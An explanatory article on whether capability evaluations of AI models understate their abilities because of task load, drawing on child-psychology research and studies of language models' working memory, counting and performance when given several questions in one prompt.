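# Do capability evaluations understate what AI models can do because of task load?

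## What does it mean for a test to hide what a model can do?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Companies run these tests before they release a model, and outside evaluators run them to judge how useful or dangerous it might be. A model can fail because it lacks the ability being tested or because it has trouble with something else the test requires, such as keeping track of a long list, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

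Suppose a company requires a receipt for any expense claim above $50. Someone shows a model one claim, a $62 taxi ride with no receipt, and asks whether it complies. The model answers that it does not. The person then pastes in twenty claims, with the taxi ride thirteenth, and asks for a verdict on each. This time the model approves the taxi ride. The rule and the claim are the same, but the model now has to match twenty amounts with their receipts and keep its verdicts in order. We can't tell from this one case whether the model can apply the rule but lost its place in the list, or whether its first answer was a lucky guess, since a guess between two possible verdicts is right half the time.

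### The vocabulary

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. With further training, it can answer questions and carry out tasks. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier output. Many current models write out their working before they answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, and the user often doesn't see it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is the software around a model that prompts it, gives it tools and manages its memory.

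Competence here means the ability that a test's designers want to measure, and performance means what the model does on a given test under given conditions. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student cheats, or understate it, as when a student freezes with nerves.

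A task demand is anything a model needs to succeed on a test other than the ability the test is meant to measure. Task load is the part of those demands that comes from how much the model must track, hold in memory or carry out, at once or in sequence. In the expense example, reading English is a task demand, and keeping twenty claims apart is task load.

Whether something counts as a demand depends on what the tester wants to know. The other nineteen claims are a demand if the tester wants to know whether the model understands the receipt rule. But if the company wants to give the model its monthly batch of claims, coping with a long list is part of the ability being tested, and a test with one claim would overstate what the model can do.

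### A harder test and a less pure one

Task demands are distinct from the difficulty of the skill being tested, so removing them is not the same as going easy on the model. The psychologists Hu and Frank (2024) illustrate this with arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers, or a wider range of operations, make the arithmetic itself harder. Turning the same sum into a word problem adds a demand without changing the arithmetic, because the test-taker now has to extract the sum from a story. In their terms, a test with fewer demands is purer, meaning that it better measures what it targets. A purer test need not be easier, because an added feature may also raise scores, as when a story about familiar objects helps some test-takers.

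Their other illustration, which has no counterpart in a school exam, is predicting the next word of a sentence. A tester can ask the model which word is most likely to come next, or read off the probability that the model assigns to the right word. Both methods are meant to measure word prediction, but the first also requires the model to interpret a question about the sentence and answer it. Hu and Frank used contrasts like this in their experiments and found that the added demands lowered smaller models' performance the most.

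### Why the score cannot separate the two

The simplest way to put this in numbers is to treat success as needing two things:

chance of success = chance of having the ability × chance of meeting the other demands

Suppose a model applies the receipt rule correctly to 95% of claims when it gets them one at a time, but keeps its place in a list of twenty only 60% of the time. Its expected score on the list is 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%. A second model that applies the rule correctly 60% of the time and keeps its place 95% of the time also scores 57%, as does a third with rates of 76% and 75%. An evaluator who sees only the 57% cannot tell these models apart, although the first would get 95% of single claims right and the second only 60%.

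The score still sets a lower limit on both chances. Neither can be above 1, so neither can be below the score of 0.57. A score of 0.95 means the ability is between 0.95 and 1, while a score of 0.10 leaves it anywhere between 0.10 and 1, so a failure is much harder to interpret than a success.

A second test narrows the possibilities further if it changes the demands but not the ability. Suppose the first model gets its claims one at a time and now scores 0.90. Its ability must be at least 0.90, so its chance of coping with the list was at most 0.57 / 0.90, or about 0.63, which means the list caused most of the original shortfall.

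The formula rests on three assumptions that often fail. The first is that the two chances are independent, which is wrong if the claims on which the model is more likely to misapply the rule are also those on which it is more likely to lose its place. The second is that the model never guesses. If a model that fails in either way then guesses between two verdicts, the expected score rises from 0.57 to 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or about 0.79, and a model with no ability scores 0.50. The third is that a model can succeed only by using the ability under test, an assumption psychologists have argued about for decades.

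### From linguistics to the nursery

The distinction comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky separated a speaker's knowledge of a language, which he called competence, from their use of it, which he called performance. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan. Chomsky attributed these to "grammatically irrelevant conditions", listing memory limitations first, rather than to a poor grasp of grammar. He thought performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker free of such limits.

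Child psychologists put the idea to more practical use. By the 1970s they had a long list of things that children under about five apparently could not do, much of it from the work of Jean Piaget. In one of his best-known tasks, a child agrees that two equal rows of checkers have the same number. The experimenter then spreads one row out, and the young child says that the longer row has more. Piaget concluded that such a child lacks a concept of number. In *Cognitive Development*, a review of the field, Gelman (1978) objected to an assumption behind the whole list, that each standard task was *the* test of its associated ability. In her laboratory's experiments, the experimenter secretly altered a small set of objects. Children between two and a half and five treated a missing or added item as a change in number, but not a longer row or a new colour. They did this only with sets of about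 two to five items, and Gelman did not claim that a three-year-old's understanding matched an eight-year-old's.

The experiment that bears most closely on task load is an older one on transitive inference, the step from "A is longer than B" and "B is longer than C" to "A is longer than C". In Piaget's version, a child sees stick A beside stick B, then B beside C, and has to compare A with C without seeing them together. Children typically failed until they were seven or eight. Bryant and Trabasso (1971), in *Transitive Inferences and Memory in Young Children*, suspected that the younger ones could draw the inference but had forgotten the premises.

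So they made sure the children remembered. They trained children aged four to six on five coloured sticks, A to E. A box hid the bottom of each stick and the tops all stuck out to the same height, so the children never saw the lengths and had to learn which colour in each pair was longer. Training covered the four neighbouring pairs (AB, BC, CD and DE), first in order and then at random, until the child chose correctly about 90% of the time. They then tested the children on all ten possible pairs, without feedback.

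The most informative pair was B and D, because the children had never seen those two sticks together and each had been the longer stick in one training pair and the shorter in another. A had always been the longer stick and E always the shorter, so a child could answer any question about those two by rote. On B and D, the children chose correctly 78% to 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those who remembered BC and CD best also did best on BD. In the formula's terms, training had raised the chance of meeting the memory demand close to 1, so the scores reflected the ability being tested.

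### The objection that the children did something else

The training was an early example of support, a change meant to lower a test's load without giving away the answer. Critics replied that the training had given the children a different way to reach the answer.

One suggestion was that the children labelled A as "big" and E as "little", then remembered that B went with the big one and D with the little one, which would require no inference. Gelman called this account tortuous and reported that a study designed to test it found no evidence for it. A better-supported idea was that the children pictured the sticks in a row and read the answer off the picture. Trabasso accepted this and did not think it damaging, since adults do the same and fitting separate pairs into a single row already takes some grasp of transitivity.

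In *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning*, Chapman and Lindenberger (1992) argued that forgetting could not fully explain children's failures, because some children remembered both premises and still failed to draw the conclusion. They also cited later studies which found that children combine the pairs into a row only when the task offers strong hints about the order. In an earlier experiment, they had compared two versions of the task. When the sticks were lined up in order of length, younger children succeeded and justified their answers by position (A is longer because it is on the right). When position carried no information, the task was harder, and the children who solved it reasoned from the premises.

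Two other psychologists, Reyna and Brainerd, had defended the version with the ordered row by comparing the row to a scratch pad. They argued that using a scratch pad for a sum doesn't show that you can't add. Chapman and Lindenberger answered that the row was more like a pile of objects for each number, which lets you find the total by counting instead of adding. Both aids reduce the load on memory, but only the scratch pad still requires you to use the original ability.

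The dispute continues. Wright (2020), in *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research*, argues that the trained five-stick task mainly measures association and the untrained three-stick task measures deliberate reasoning. In his experiments, performance improved with age on the three-stick task but not on the five-stick task. He also describes a study in which a five-year-old and two adults with a similar mental age learned two separate five-item series. Asked to compare B from one series with D from the other, they chose B every time. They cannot have inferred this, because no premise connected the two series. The study had only three participants, but it shows that heavy training can produce the "right" answer where there is nothing to reason from.

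Wright also points out that support can add to the memory load it is meant to reduce. Using five sticks instead of three raises the number of pairwise relations from three to ten, and the number of premises the child must learn from two to four. This is why the five-stick version needed so much training.

It seems that forgetting can make a child fail a test of inference, and that Bryant and Trabasso were right to control for it. It is much less clear whether the children who then succeeded were doing what Piaget's task required.

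### A test with several demands at once

A more recent case shows how much a small change in a test's demands can change the score. In the standard false-belief test, Sally puts a marble in one container and leaves, and Anne moves it to another. The child has to say where Sally will look. Children under about four usually point to where the marble really is, as if they did not understand that Sally could be mistaken. Setoh, Scott and Baillargeon (2016), in *Two-and-a-half-year-olds succeed at a traditional false-belief task*, thought that children failed because of two other demands: suppressing the urge to point at the marble's real location, and interpreting and answering a question while holding the story in mind.

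The researchers lowered the first demand by having the character's brother take her apple away, so that the toddlers did not know where it was. They lowered the second by adding two practice questions to the story ("Where is Emma's ball?"), each with two pictures to choose between. They then undid these changes one at a time, with 32 toddlers in each experiment. A toddler who guessed would have a 50% chance of being right.

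| Version of the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Apple taken away, two practice questions with two pictures each | 78% |
| Same, but only one picture per practice question | 59% |
| Same, but only one practice question | 59% |
| Two full practice questions, but apple moved to the other container | 22% |

The two middle results do not differ reliably from guessing. The last is reliably worse than guessing, because the toddlers pointed to where they knew the apple was. Changes that an adult would hardly notice moved the score between 22% and 78%, and neither adjustment was enough by itself. This is hard to reconcile with a formula that multiplies independent chances. Setoh and colleagues think that the demands draw on one limited pool of processing resources, and that a child who could handle each demand alone may be overwhelmed by the total. The numbers leave out 24 toddlers who never pointed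 when asked, so they cover only children who could already cope with the format.

*Continuity in false belief understanding from 33 to 52 months of age* (Sodian, Kaltefleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes how critics raised the same objection as before. The practice questions might have taught the toddlers to point to wherever the apple was last seen, which was the correct answer. The original researchers thought this unlikely because each of the two practice questions had offered a choice between two alternatives. Other critics proposed that the toddlers simply associated the apple with the girl and the container she had put it in. The reply was that toddlers under heavier demands should rely more on such a shortcut, yet those who got only one practice question guessed. Sodian and colleagues also followed 75 children who took the easier test at 33 months. Their results predicted success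 nineteen months later on a test about a misleading candy box, even after accounting for language and self-control, but not on a test about where someone would look for his mittens. If the toddlers had merely learned a trick about locations, one would expect the reverse. But if children have the same understanding throughout, the early results should have predicted success on both later tests.

### What is trivial for a person

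Experimenters who test children were once children themselves, but they have no such experience to draw on when they test models. Here Millière and Rathkopf see a systematic error they call auxiliary oversight, the tendency to assume that a model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it. They argue that people readily doubt that a model's success reflects real competence, but rarely apply the same doubt to its failures.

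They call something an auxiliary demand only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Neither condition depends on how the task feels to a person. Whether a demand is trivial depends on how the system in question works, so a step that is effortless for people may make a model fail. The reverse can also happen. Hu and Frank note that a child who answers aloud has to plan the movements of speech, while a model does not.

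Their main example is a dispute from 2023 and 2024 about letter puzzles, in which the solver sees one string of letters change into another and must change a new string in the same way. Language models of the time matched or beat the average person on these. When other researchers shuffled the alphabet used in the puzzles, the models' scores dropped, and the researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. The original researchers replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, which those models did badly unless they could run code. People have to count too, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet as often as they like. Models now routinely write long working and run code, so counting is a much smaller obstacle, but the argument applies equally to other test demands that today's models handle badly.

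In some comparisons between people and models, the people have had help that goes unmentioned. A 2022 study found that humans beat language models at matching subjects with verbs across deeply nested clauses, but the humans had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the test itself. In 2023, another researcher gave the models a few worked examples, and they did as well as the humans or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the humans had faced.

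It would be easy to make the same mistake with the list of twenty expense claims. A clerk would hardly find the other nineteen a burden, but that doesn't show how a model would handle them. An evaluator has to measure how much, if at all, they lower the model's performance.

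## Do language models have a limited working memory?

People lose their place in a long list because their working memory is small. Working memory is the ability to hold a few pieces of information in mind and use them. Most people can repeat about seven digits they have just seen and reverse about five. Some language models also get worse as the number of items grows, and they make some of the same mistakes as people. It isn't obvious why they would have a limit like this, because the list stays in the model's context window and the model can consult all of it each time it writes a token.

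A model uses earlier text through a mechanism called attention, carried out by many attention heads. At each position, each head computes its own score for every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. All the earlier text remains available, so if a model fails on a long list, the failure must arise when it retrieves an item or uses what it has retrieved.

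### The n-back dispute

Much of the argument has been about the n-back task, in which a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter n positions earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters k, t, k, r, r, the third letter is a match because the first is also k. The fifth letter, r, is not a match because the third is k. But the fourth letter is also r, and someone who remembers seeing an r without remembering where may report a match. Psychologists call a letter like the fifth one a lure. People usually get much worse at around 3-back.

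Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the test to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. For each n from 1 to 3 they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches in each. They scored the answers with a measure called sensitivity, or d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model reports a match when there is one, and the false-alarm rate is how often it does so when there isn't. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that guesses scores 0, even if it gives one answer more often than the other. A model that reports a match on 69% of matches and 31% of non-matches scores about 1.

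The researchers had decided in advance that a drop to about 1 would indicate a capacity limit, and GPT-3.5 reached that level at 3-back. They concluded that its working memory was strikingly similar to a person's. Neither telling the model after each letter whether it had been right nor asking it to think step by step changed the pattern. The step-by-step result is weak evidence, though, because the instructions had the model give its reasoning after its answer, too late to affect the answer. GPT-4 did far better, but the researchers did not test it beyond 3-back because of the cost.

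Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, replied that a model might fail because it misunderstood the task. They reused the same letter sequences but had each model name the two letters it was comparing, as in "k and t are different". This let them check whether a model given the 2-back task was doing some other m-back task instead.

The weakest models were doing the wrong task. Four of the eight models got 1-back perfectly right but named the correct letter at most 22% of the time on 2-back and 3-back. Hu and Lewis found that one of these, Qwen 1.5 14B, did 1-back from start to finish, even after a full worked example of the right task. They then gave it practice sequences of only four letters, with corrections, and in ten attempts it never got two in a row right. We would say that a person who did this had not understood the instructions.

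GPT-3.5 was in the middle group, scoring 51% on 2-back. The other model in that group, Gemma 2 27B, started with 2-back but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through. To find out why, Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with answers that fitted 1-back. The more of these answers its context contained, the more it continued to do 1-back. Its own mistakes seem to have served as examples of the wrong task.

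The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back, 93% on 3-back and 57% on 10-back. Its 10-back accuracy was 72% when it first saw worked examples of every easier version. So language models have no general limit of three items. But accuracy still fell steadily as n grew, and misunderstanding can't explain the decline because the model clearly understood the task.

Hu and Lewis also tried an answer format in which the model had to recite the last n letters before comparing any of them. Scores rose a great deal, even for the weakest models. They didn't count this result as a measure of memory because people have no time to recite the letters between one and the next. It is still useful to evaluators because it shows that a change in the answer format removed much of the failure. The format gives the model a slot for each letter, which saves it from having to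 track them silently, but it also spells out the task, so the result doesn't show which of these helped.

Other memory tests make a simple storage limit very unlikely. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave six open models from 2024 a set of standard tests. The models repeated 50 digits in order almost without error, but their accuracy at reversing 15 digits ranged from 0% to 83%. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models also repeated digits nearly perfectly, but their accuracy fell sharply when they had to reverse them. All the digits were in the prompt in both tasks, so the difficulty was in manipulating them.

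### Finding an item and reading it

There are two accounts of why models make errors on the 2-back task. On the precision account, attention scores the letters one and three back almost as highly as the letter two back, so the model reads the wrong one. On the interference account, attention selects the right letter, but its content mixes with that of the other letters inside the model, which leads to a wrong answer. Both accounts predict errors on lures, which are letters that match a nearby position instead of the one two back, so a model's answers alone can't show which account is right.

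Gong (2026) tested the two accounts in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* by looking inside 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model saw three solved sequences and then a test sequence with the correct answers to all earlier letters filled in, so it could not drift by copying its own mistakes, as Gemma had. Gong also checked which m-back rule best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule was the wrong one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or above.

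The models' median d′ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. For a model that is equally likely to miss a match and to report a false one, this is a fall from 90% correct at 1-back to 60% at 6-back. Most of the errors were on lures. On 2-back, the typical model reported a match for 79% of the lures one place away from the target, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

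Gong then looked for the attention heads that most affected the answer. Gong ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. For the five most important heads, Gong checked where attention went when the model missed a true match. Under the precision account, attention should have gone to the wrong place. It did so on a median of 16% of misses at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. In most of the other misses, either attention was on the right letter but the heads' output pointed to the wrong answer, or the output was correct but later layers lost it.

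In more than 90% of false alarms on lures, by contrast, attention went to a neighbouring letter, usually the lure. Taken alone, this seems to favour the precision account. According to Gong, however, the heads attend to a letter that looks like the current one, and on a lure trial that letter is in the wrong place. The error is counting it as a match, and to avoid that the model needs information about how far back the letter was.

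The models' internal activity contained this information. Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell matches from lures. Given one of each at 2-back, the probe picked out the match almost every time, while the models' own preferences did so only 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Even when a model had mistaken a lure for a match, the probe correctly identified the lure in a median of 95% of cases at 2-back and 86% at 3-back.

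A probe can find information that a model cannot use, so changing the models and measuring the effect gives better evidence. Gong made attention sharper in some runs, and in others left attention unchanged but removed half of the signal identifying each non-target letter.

| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
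| Remove a random part of the signal, of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's identity instead (2- and 3-back only) | −1.54 |

Removing the other letters' identity helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and n that Gong counted. The typical false-alarm rate at 2- and 3-back fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate barely changed. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 1.60 to 3.38 on 3-back, above its unaided score on 2-back.

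A small model of the decision shows why sharpening does so little. In slightly simplified notation,

d′ = (S − (1 − r)L) / √((1 − r)²D² + Z²)

where S is how strongly a true match pushes the model towards the right answer, L is how strongly lures push it towards a false alarm, D is the variation that the other letters add, Z is all other noise, and r is the share of the other letters' content that the experimenter removes. Suppose S is 3 and the other three are 1. With nothing removed, d′ is 1.41. Removing half of the content raises it to 2.24. Sharpening a head removes only the unwanted content which that head lets in, and many other heads and layers let in more. If that comes to 5% of the total, d′ rises only to 1.49. The formula doesn't explain everything, since it predicts that removing all of the content should work best, and in the experiment removing half worked better.

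These models mostly found the right item, or had the information to tell that they had found the wrong one, but then misread it. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues had already found signs of this in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (2026). The models they studied store several items in overlapping form, and suppressing some of that content improved performance. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, to do the task perfectly with only two layers. Gong got a similar result, and found that blurry attention does limit a network with a single layer. Real language models have many layers, so their basic design doesn't force this limit on them. The limit seems to come from what they learn in training.

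This evidence is limited. The models date from 2019 to 2024 and are very small by current standards. The evidence about attention is weakest for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its top heads were focused elsewhere on 68% of the misses at 2-back, perhaps because larger models spread the work over more heads. But the same model also made the largest single gain when the other letters were removed, at 3-back, which fits the interference account. The intervention also requires the experimenter to know which letter is the target, so it can't be used to help a model in a real test.

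Newer models don't struggle with n-back in its usual form either. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks, including 1- to 3-back and reversing digits, to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were close to perfect on all ten. The human participants could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat 20. Oddly, the small models did about as well as the large ones. One of the small models was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose close successor had scored only 67% on 3-back when tested by de Langis and colleagues. The two groups may have got different results because they presented the letters differently. If so, a model's capacity measured in one format is weak evidence of its capacity in another.

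Interference also occurs in large models and with material other than letters. *Unable to Forget* (2025) describes a test in which a value changes repeatedly and the model has to give the latest one. In models ranging from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters, accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of earlier values, with no sign of levelling off. Input length did not explain the fall. This test is closer to ordinary work than n-back is. For example, a model asked for an account balance that has changed forty times has forty earlier balances in its context that it could plausibly give by mistake.

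### When nothing is written down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* that a proper test of working memory must use information that appears nowhere in the text. They object to n-back tasks because the letters stay in the model's context, so the model can look back at them, which a person can't do.

In their simplest test, the conversation begins with a request to think of a number from 1 to 10 and a reply saying that the model has done so. The researchers then ask whether the number is 1. They repeat this 200 times from the same starting point, and do the same for each of the other numbers. If the model had really picked a number, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to about 1. Seven of the 17 models never said yes, so their total was 0. Models that write out their reasoning did no better overall.

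The researchers themselves wrote the reply saying that the model had thought of a number, so the models never had a chance to pick one. A total near 1 wouldn't prove much either, because a model that said yes at random a tenth of the time would get the same result. But the test does illustrate a difference between people and language models that matters for evaluation. A person can keep a number in mind between two questions without writing it down, whereas a model mostly has to work from the text in front of it, so it has to redo any intermediate step whose result isn't there.

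### Counting identical items

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found a case in which the obvious remedy, letting the model write down its intermediate results, doesn't help. They gave models a row of identical items, such as the letter a repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were. The models could not run code, which would have made the task trivial. Dai and Fan increased the length step by step to find the point at which a model no longer gave the exact number more than half the time, which they call its counting capacity.

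Across the 205 models tested, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a model's limit and then collapsed, typically over a range a tenth as long as the limit. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317, apart from a few isolated slips. Between the oldest and newest models, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. This limit has changed little, unlike the limit on n-back.

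How high a model can count depends partly on the format of the list. One model could count to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Dai and Fan therefore tested 16 models on 11 formats, and found that differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance and differences between formats for 6%. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across formats.

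Dai and Fan looked for the count inside six open models. Past the limit, the early layers still carried a rough signal that rose with the true number, but the last layers did not pass it on. This partly resembles Gong's finding that models have information that doesn't reach the answer. However, Gong's probes could recover almost everything the model needed, whereas no layer in Dai and Fan's models still held the exact count.

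To test whether other work uses up the same capacity, the main question for task load, Dai and Fan placed a second task before the row of items. In single runs, one extra task lowered the counting capacity of two models by 36% and 28%, but that effect disappeared when they repeated each condition five times. One effect per model remained. Following a chain of references lowered Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to 67% of its usual value, and applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's to 81%. Merely adding text of the same length lowered Gemini's capacity to 91%, and the difference between 81% and 91% isn't reliable. These results only weakly support a common pool of capacity like the one Setoh and colleagues proposed for toddlers. Separate experiments are needed to test whether models do worse with many real tasks in one prompt.

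### State that can be written down

Dai and Fan compared each of 77 models with its reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in counting capacity was zero. Individual models gained or lost a lot of capacity, so reasoning affects how they count but doesn't reliably make them better at it.

Their explanation is that a note helps a model continue a task only if it names a place in the text that the model can find again. A model adding up the expense claims from the earlier example can write "total after claim 13: $840" and go on to claim 14. But if a model counting a row of 200 identical letters writes "90 so far", it has to find the ninetieth letter to carry on. Because the letters all look the same, it can only find that one by counting.

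People get around this by ticking off each letter with a pencil as they count, which makes the letters distinguishable. A model can't mark its input, but it could copy the row out and number the letters as it goes. That requires copying the row accurately, and in the two models that Dai and Fan tested, plain copying also broke down after a few hundred items. Both models could copy longer rows than they could count, so losing their place while copying can't fully explain why they miscount.

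If the explanation is right, reasoning should help with an equally long task if its steps are easy to tell apart. Dai and Fan tested this with a task in which four objects repeatedly swap places and the model has to say where they end up. The model can write down the positions after each swap. Reasoning increased the number of swaps that models could handle in 12 of 13 cases, by a median factor of 4.6. It increased the same models' counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07. Three models also followed chains of references and streams of updates well beyond the length at which they lost count.

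Dai and Fan think that the distinction applies to much more than rows of letters. They suggest that long projects depend on a sense of the whole that no single note records. Their example is a research hypothesis drawn from every result so far, including the failures, but it doesn't seem to fit very well. Experiments differ from one another, and a researcher can list them by name and go back to each. A list may still not be enough to form a good hypothesis, but not because the notes have nothing specific to refer to.

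Dai and Fan found that a model's counting capacity correlates with the length of task it can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, even after controlling for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74). This result is based on 24 models, and they found it by searching through 66 benchmarks, although it survives a correction for that search. It is much less clear that knowing a model's counting capacity improves predictions of how long a task it can handle. Dai and Fan say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

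Even the narrower version of the distinction implies that notes should help a lot when the model can say what each one refers to and find it again, as with claim numbers, file names or dated entries, and much less when the items are hard to tell apart. This applies to a reasoning trace within one answer, and presumably also to notes that a model keeps across many turns. It also suggests that numbering the items in a test would be an easy way to support the model. Numbering doesn't reveal any answers unless the task is to count the items, in which case the last number is the answer.

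## Does a model do better when it is given fewer tasks at once?

The simplest way to lower task load is to give the model fewer tasks at once. For example, an evaluator could split twenty expense claims into four batches of five, or present them one at a time. Scores often rise as a result, but this can happen for two reasons, and only one of them means that the score on the full list understated what the model can do.

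One reason is that a longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model gets 98% of claims right however many it sees. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, and for twenty it is about 0.67. An evaluator who accepts only flawless batches will see the score fall, even though the model is just as accurate on each claim. The other reason is that the model may get worse at each claim when it has others to deal with. To find out whether this is happening, an evaluator has to score every claim separately and check whether the average falls below 98%.

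*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) shows both effects in its review of earlier tests of this kind. One of them, *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), tested models on up to ten instructions about the form of a single answer, such as how many paragraphs to write. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, followed a single instruction 94% of the time. At that rate, it would have followed all ten instructions in 54% of its answers (0.94¹⁰). But with ten instructions, its success rate on each one fell to 85%, which predicts that it would follow all ten in 20% of its answers. The measured figure was 21%.

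The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models a short writing task with one to twelve constraints and checked each constraint with a program. On average, models met a single constraint 72% of the time, and each added constraint lowered the per-constraint rate to 92.2% of its previous level. With eight constraints, models met each one about 41% of the time but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. That is still well above 0.41⁸, the rate expected if every constraint independently had a 41% chance of being met, presumably because the averages mix strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, met every constraint in less than half of its responses when given seven. Asking models to plan before they wrote did not help.

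These tests can't show that load caused the lower success on each instruction, because all the instructions apply to the same text. Writing three paragraphs without the letter e is harder if the sentences must also get steadily longer. Adding instructions therefore makes the writing harder as well as giving the model more to keep track of. Tests with unrelated questions avoid this problem, because the answer to one question doesn't restrict the answer to another.

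### Several questions in one prompt

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) took questions from seven standard benchmarks, put several into each prompt and had 34 models answer them one by one. Each prompt held two to five questions for the hardest benchmarks and three to twelve for the easiest. Each question appeared once in every position, so none benefited from always coming first. They scored each answer separately, so accumulated errors can't explain a fall in the average.

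How much a model's score fell depended mostly on how hard the questions were. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model of early 2025, scored 96.20% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when given one problem at a time and 96.16% when given several at once. On MATH-500, which is harder, its score fell from 97.0% to 92.1%. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, it fell from 81.7% to 52.5%.

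Two small models both scored 83.4% on MATH-500 when given one question at a time, but with several questions per prompt, one fell to 42.5% and the other only to 73.2%. The second had been trained to control the length of its reasoning. Pan and colleagues think much of the loss comes from overthinking, in which a model writes far more reasoning than a question needs. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made almost no difference, so running out of space was not the main problem.

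Shu, Huang and colleagues (*DialogueReason*, 2025) saw even larger losses when they gave QwQ-32B, another 2025 reasoning model, up to ten questions at once. Its AIME score fell from 74.4% with one question to 26.7% with ten. Its reasoning trace was only 3% longer for ten questions than for one, so each question got about a tenth of the usual reasoning. In one response, the model worked on the first of five questions and never answered the other four.

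Neither experiment shows that models failed at questions they could reliably answer. DeepSeek-R1 got 18% of the AIME questions wrong even when it saw them one at a time, and it may have solved many of the others only some of the time. A small disturbance would be enough to make it fail questions that it solves inconsistently.

### Tasks the model can already do

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, dealt with this by choosing tasks separately for each model. They kept a task only if the model solved it alone in three out of three attempts, a method other evaluators can also use. A model that solves a task 80% of the time will still pass this filter about half the time, so they measured single-task accuracy again in fresh runs as the baseline. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of the selected tasks, unchanged, into one prompt and scored each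 answer separately.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, every model was less accurate when the prompt contained several questions, even on questions it had solved three times out of three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions in the prompt. The seven open models in the study also did worse on five other datasets, four of them in mathematics.

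Most models showed no such loss on two datasets that need very little reasoning. OneWordQA asks for simple facts such as capital cities and chemical symbols, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take a few common-sense steps. When Li and colleagues divided these datasets into random batches of six, most models did slightly better than on single questions. One model's score on OneWordQA fell from 81.5% to 28.6%, but mainly because it often stopped following the required answer format, so most of the drop presumably doesn't reflect a loss of knowledge.

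The 7-point loss for Opus 5 is larger than it would be in an ordinary test. When Li and colleagues ran all of GPQA-Diamond in random batches of six, including the questions Opus 5 often gets wrong, Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points. Part of the difference must come from the smaller batches. The selection of questions also matters, because a model can hardly improve on questions it almost always solves alone, but in a batch it may solve some that it usually gets wrong.

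These results show that the open models lost more on the same random batches of six. The three whose names begin with R1 are small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Model | Score on single questions | Change in batches of six (points) | Change in tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | −25.5 | −80.5% |
| R1 Llama 8B | 47.7% | −15.6 | −76.2% |
| R1 Qwen3 8B | 60.8% | −12.6 | −73.6% |
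| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7% | −10.3 | −67.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | −5.3 | −67.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.5% | −9.7 | −67.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | −4.0 | −36.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | −0.9 | −18.2% |

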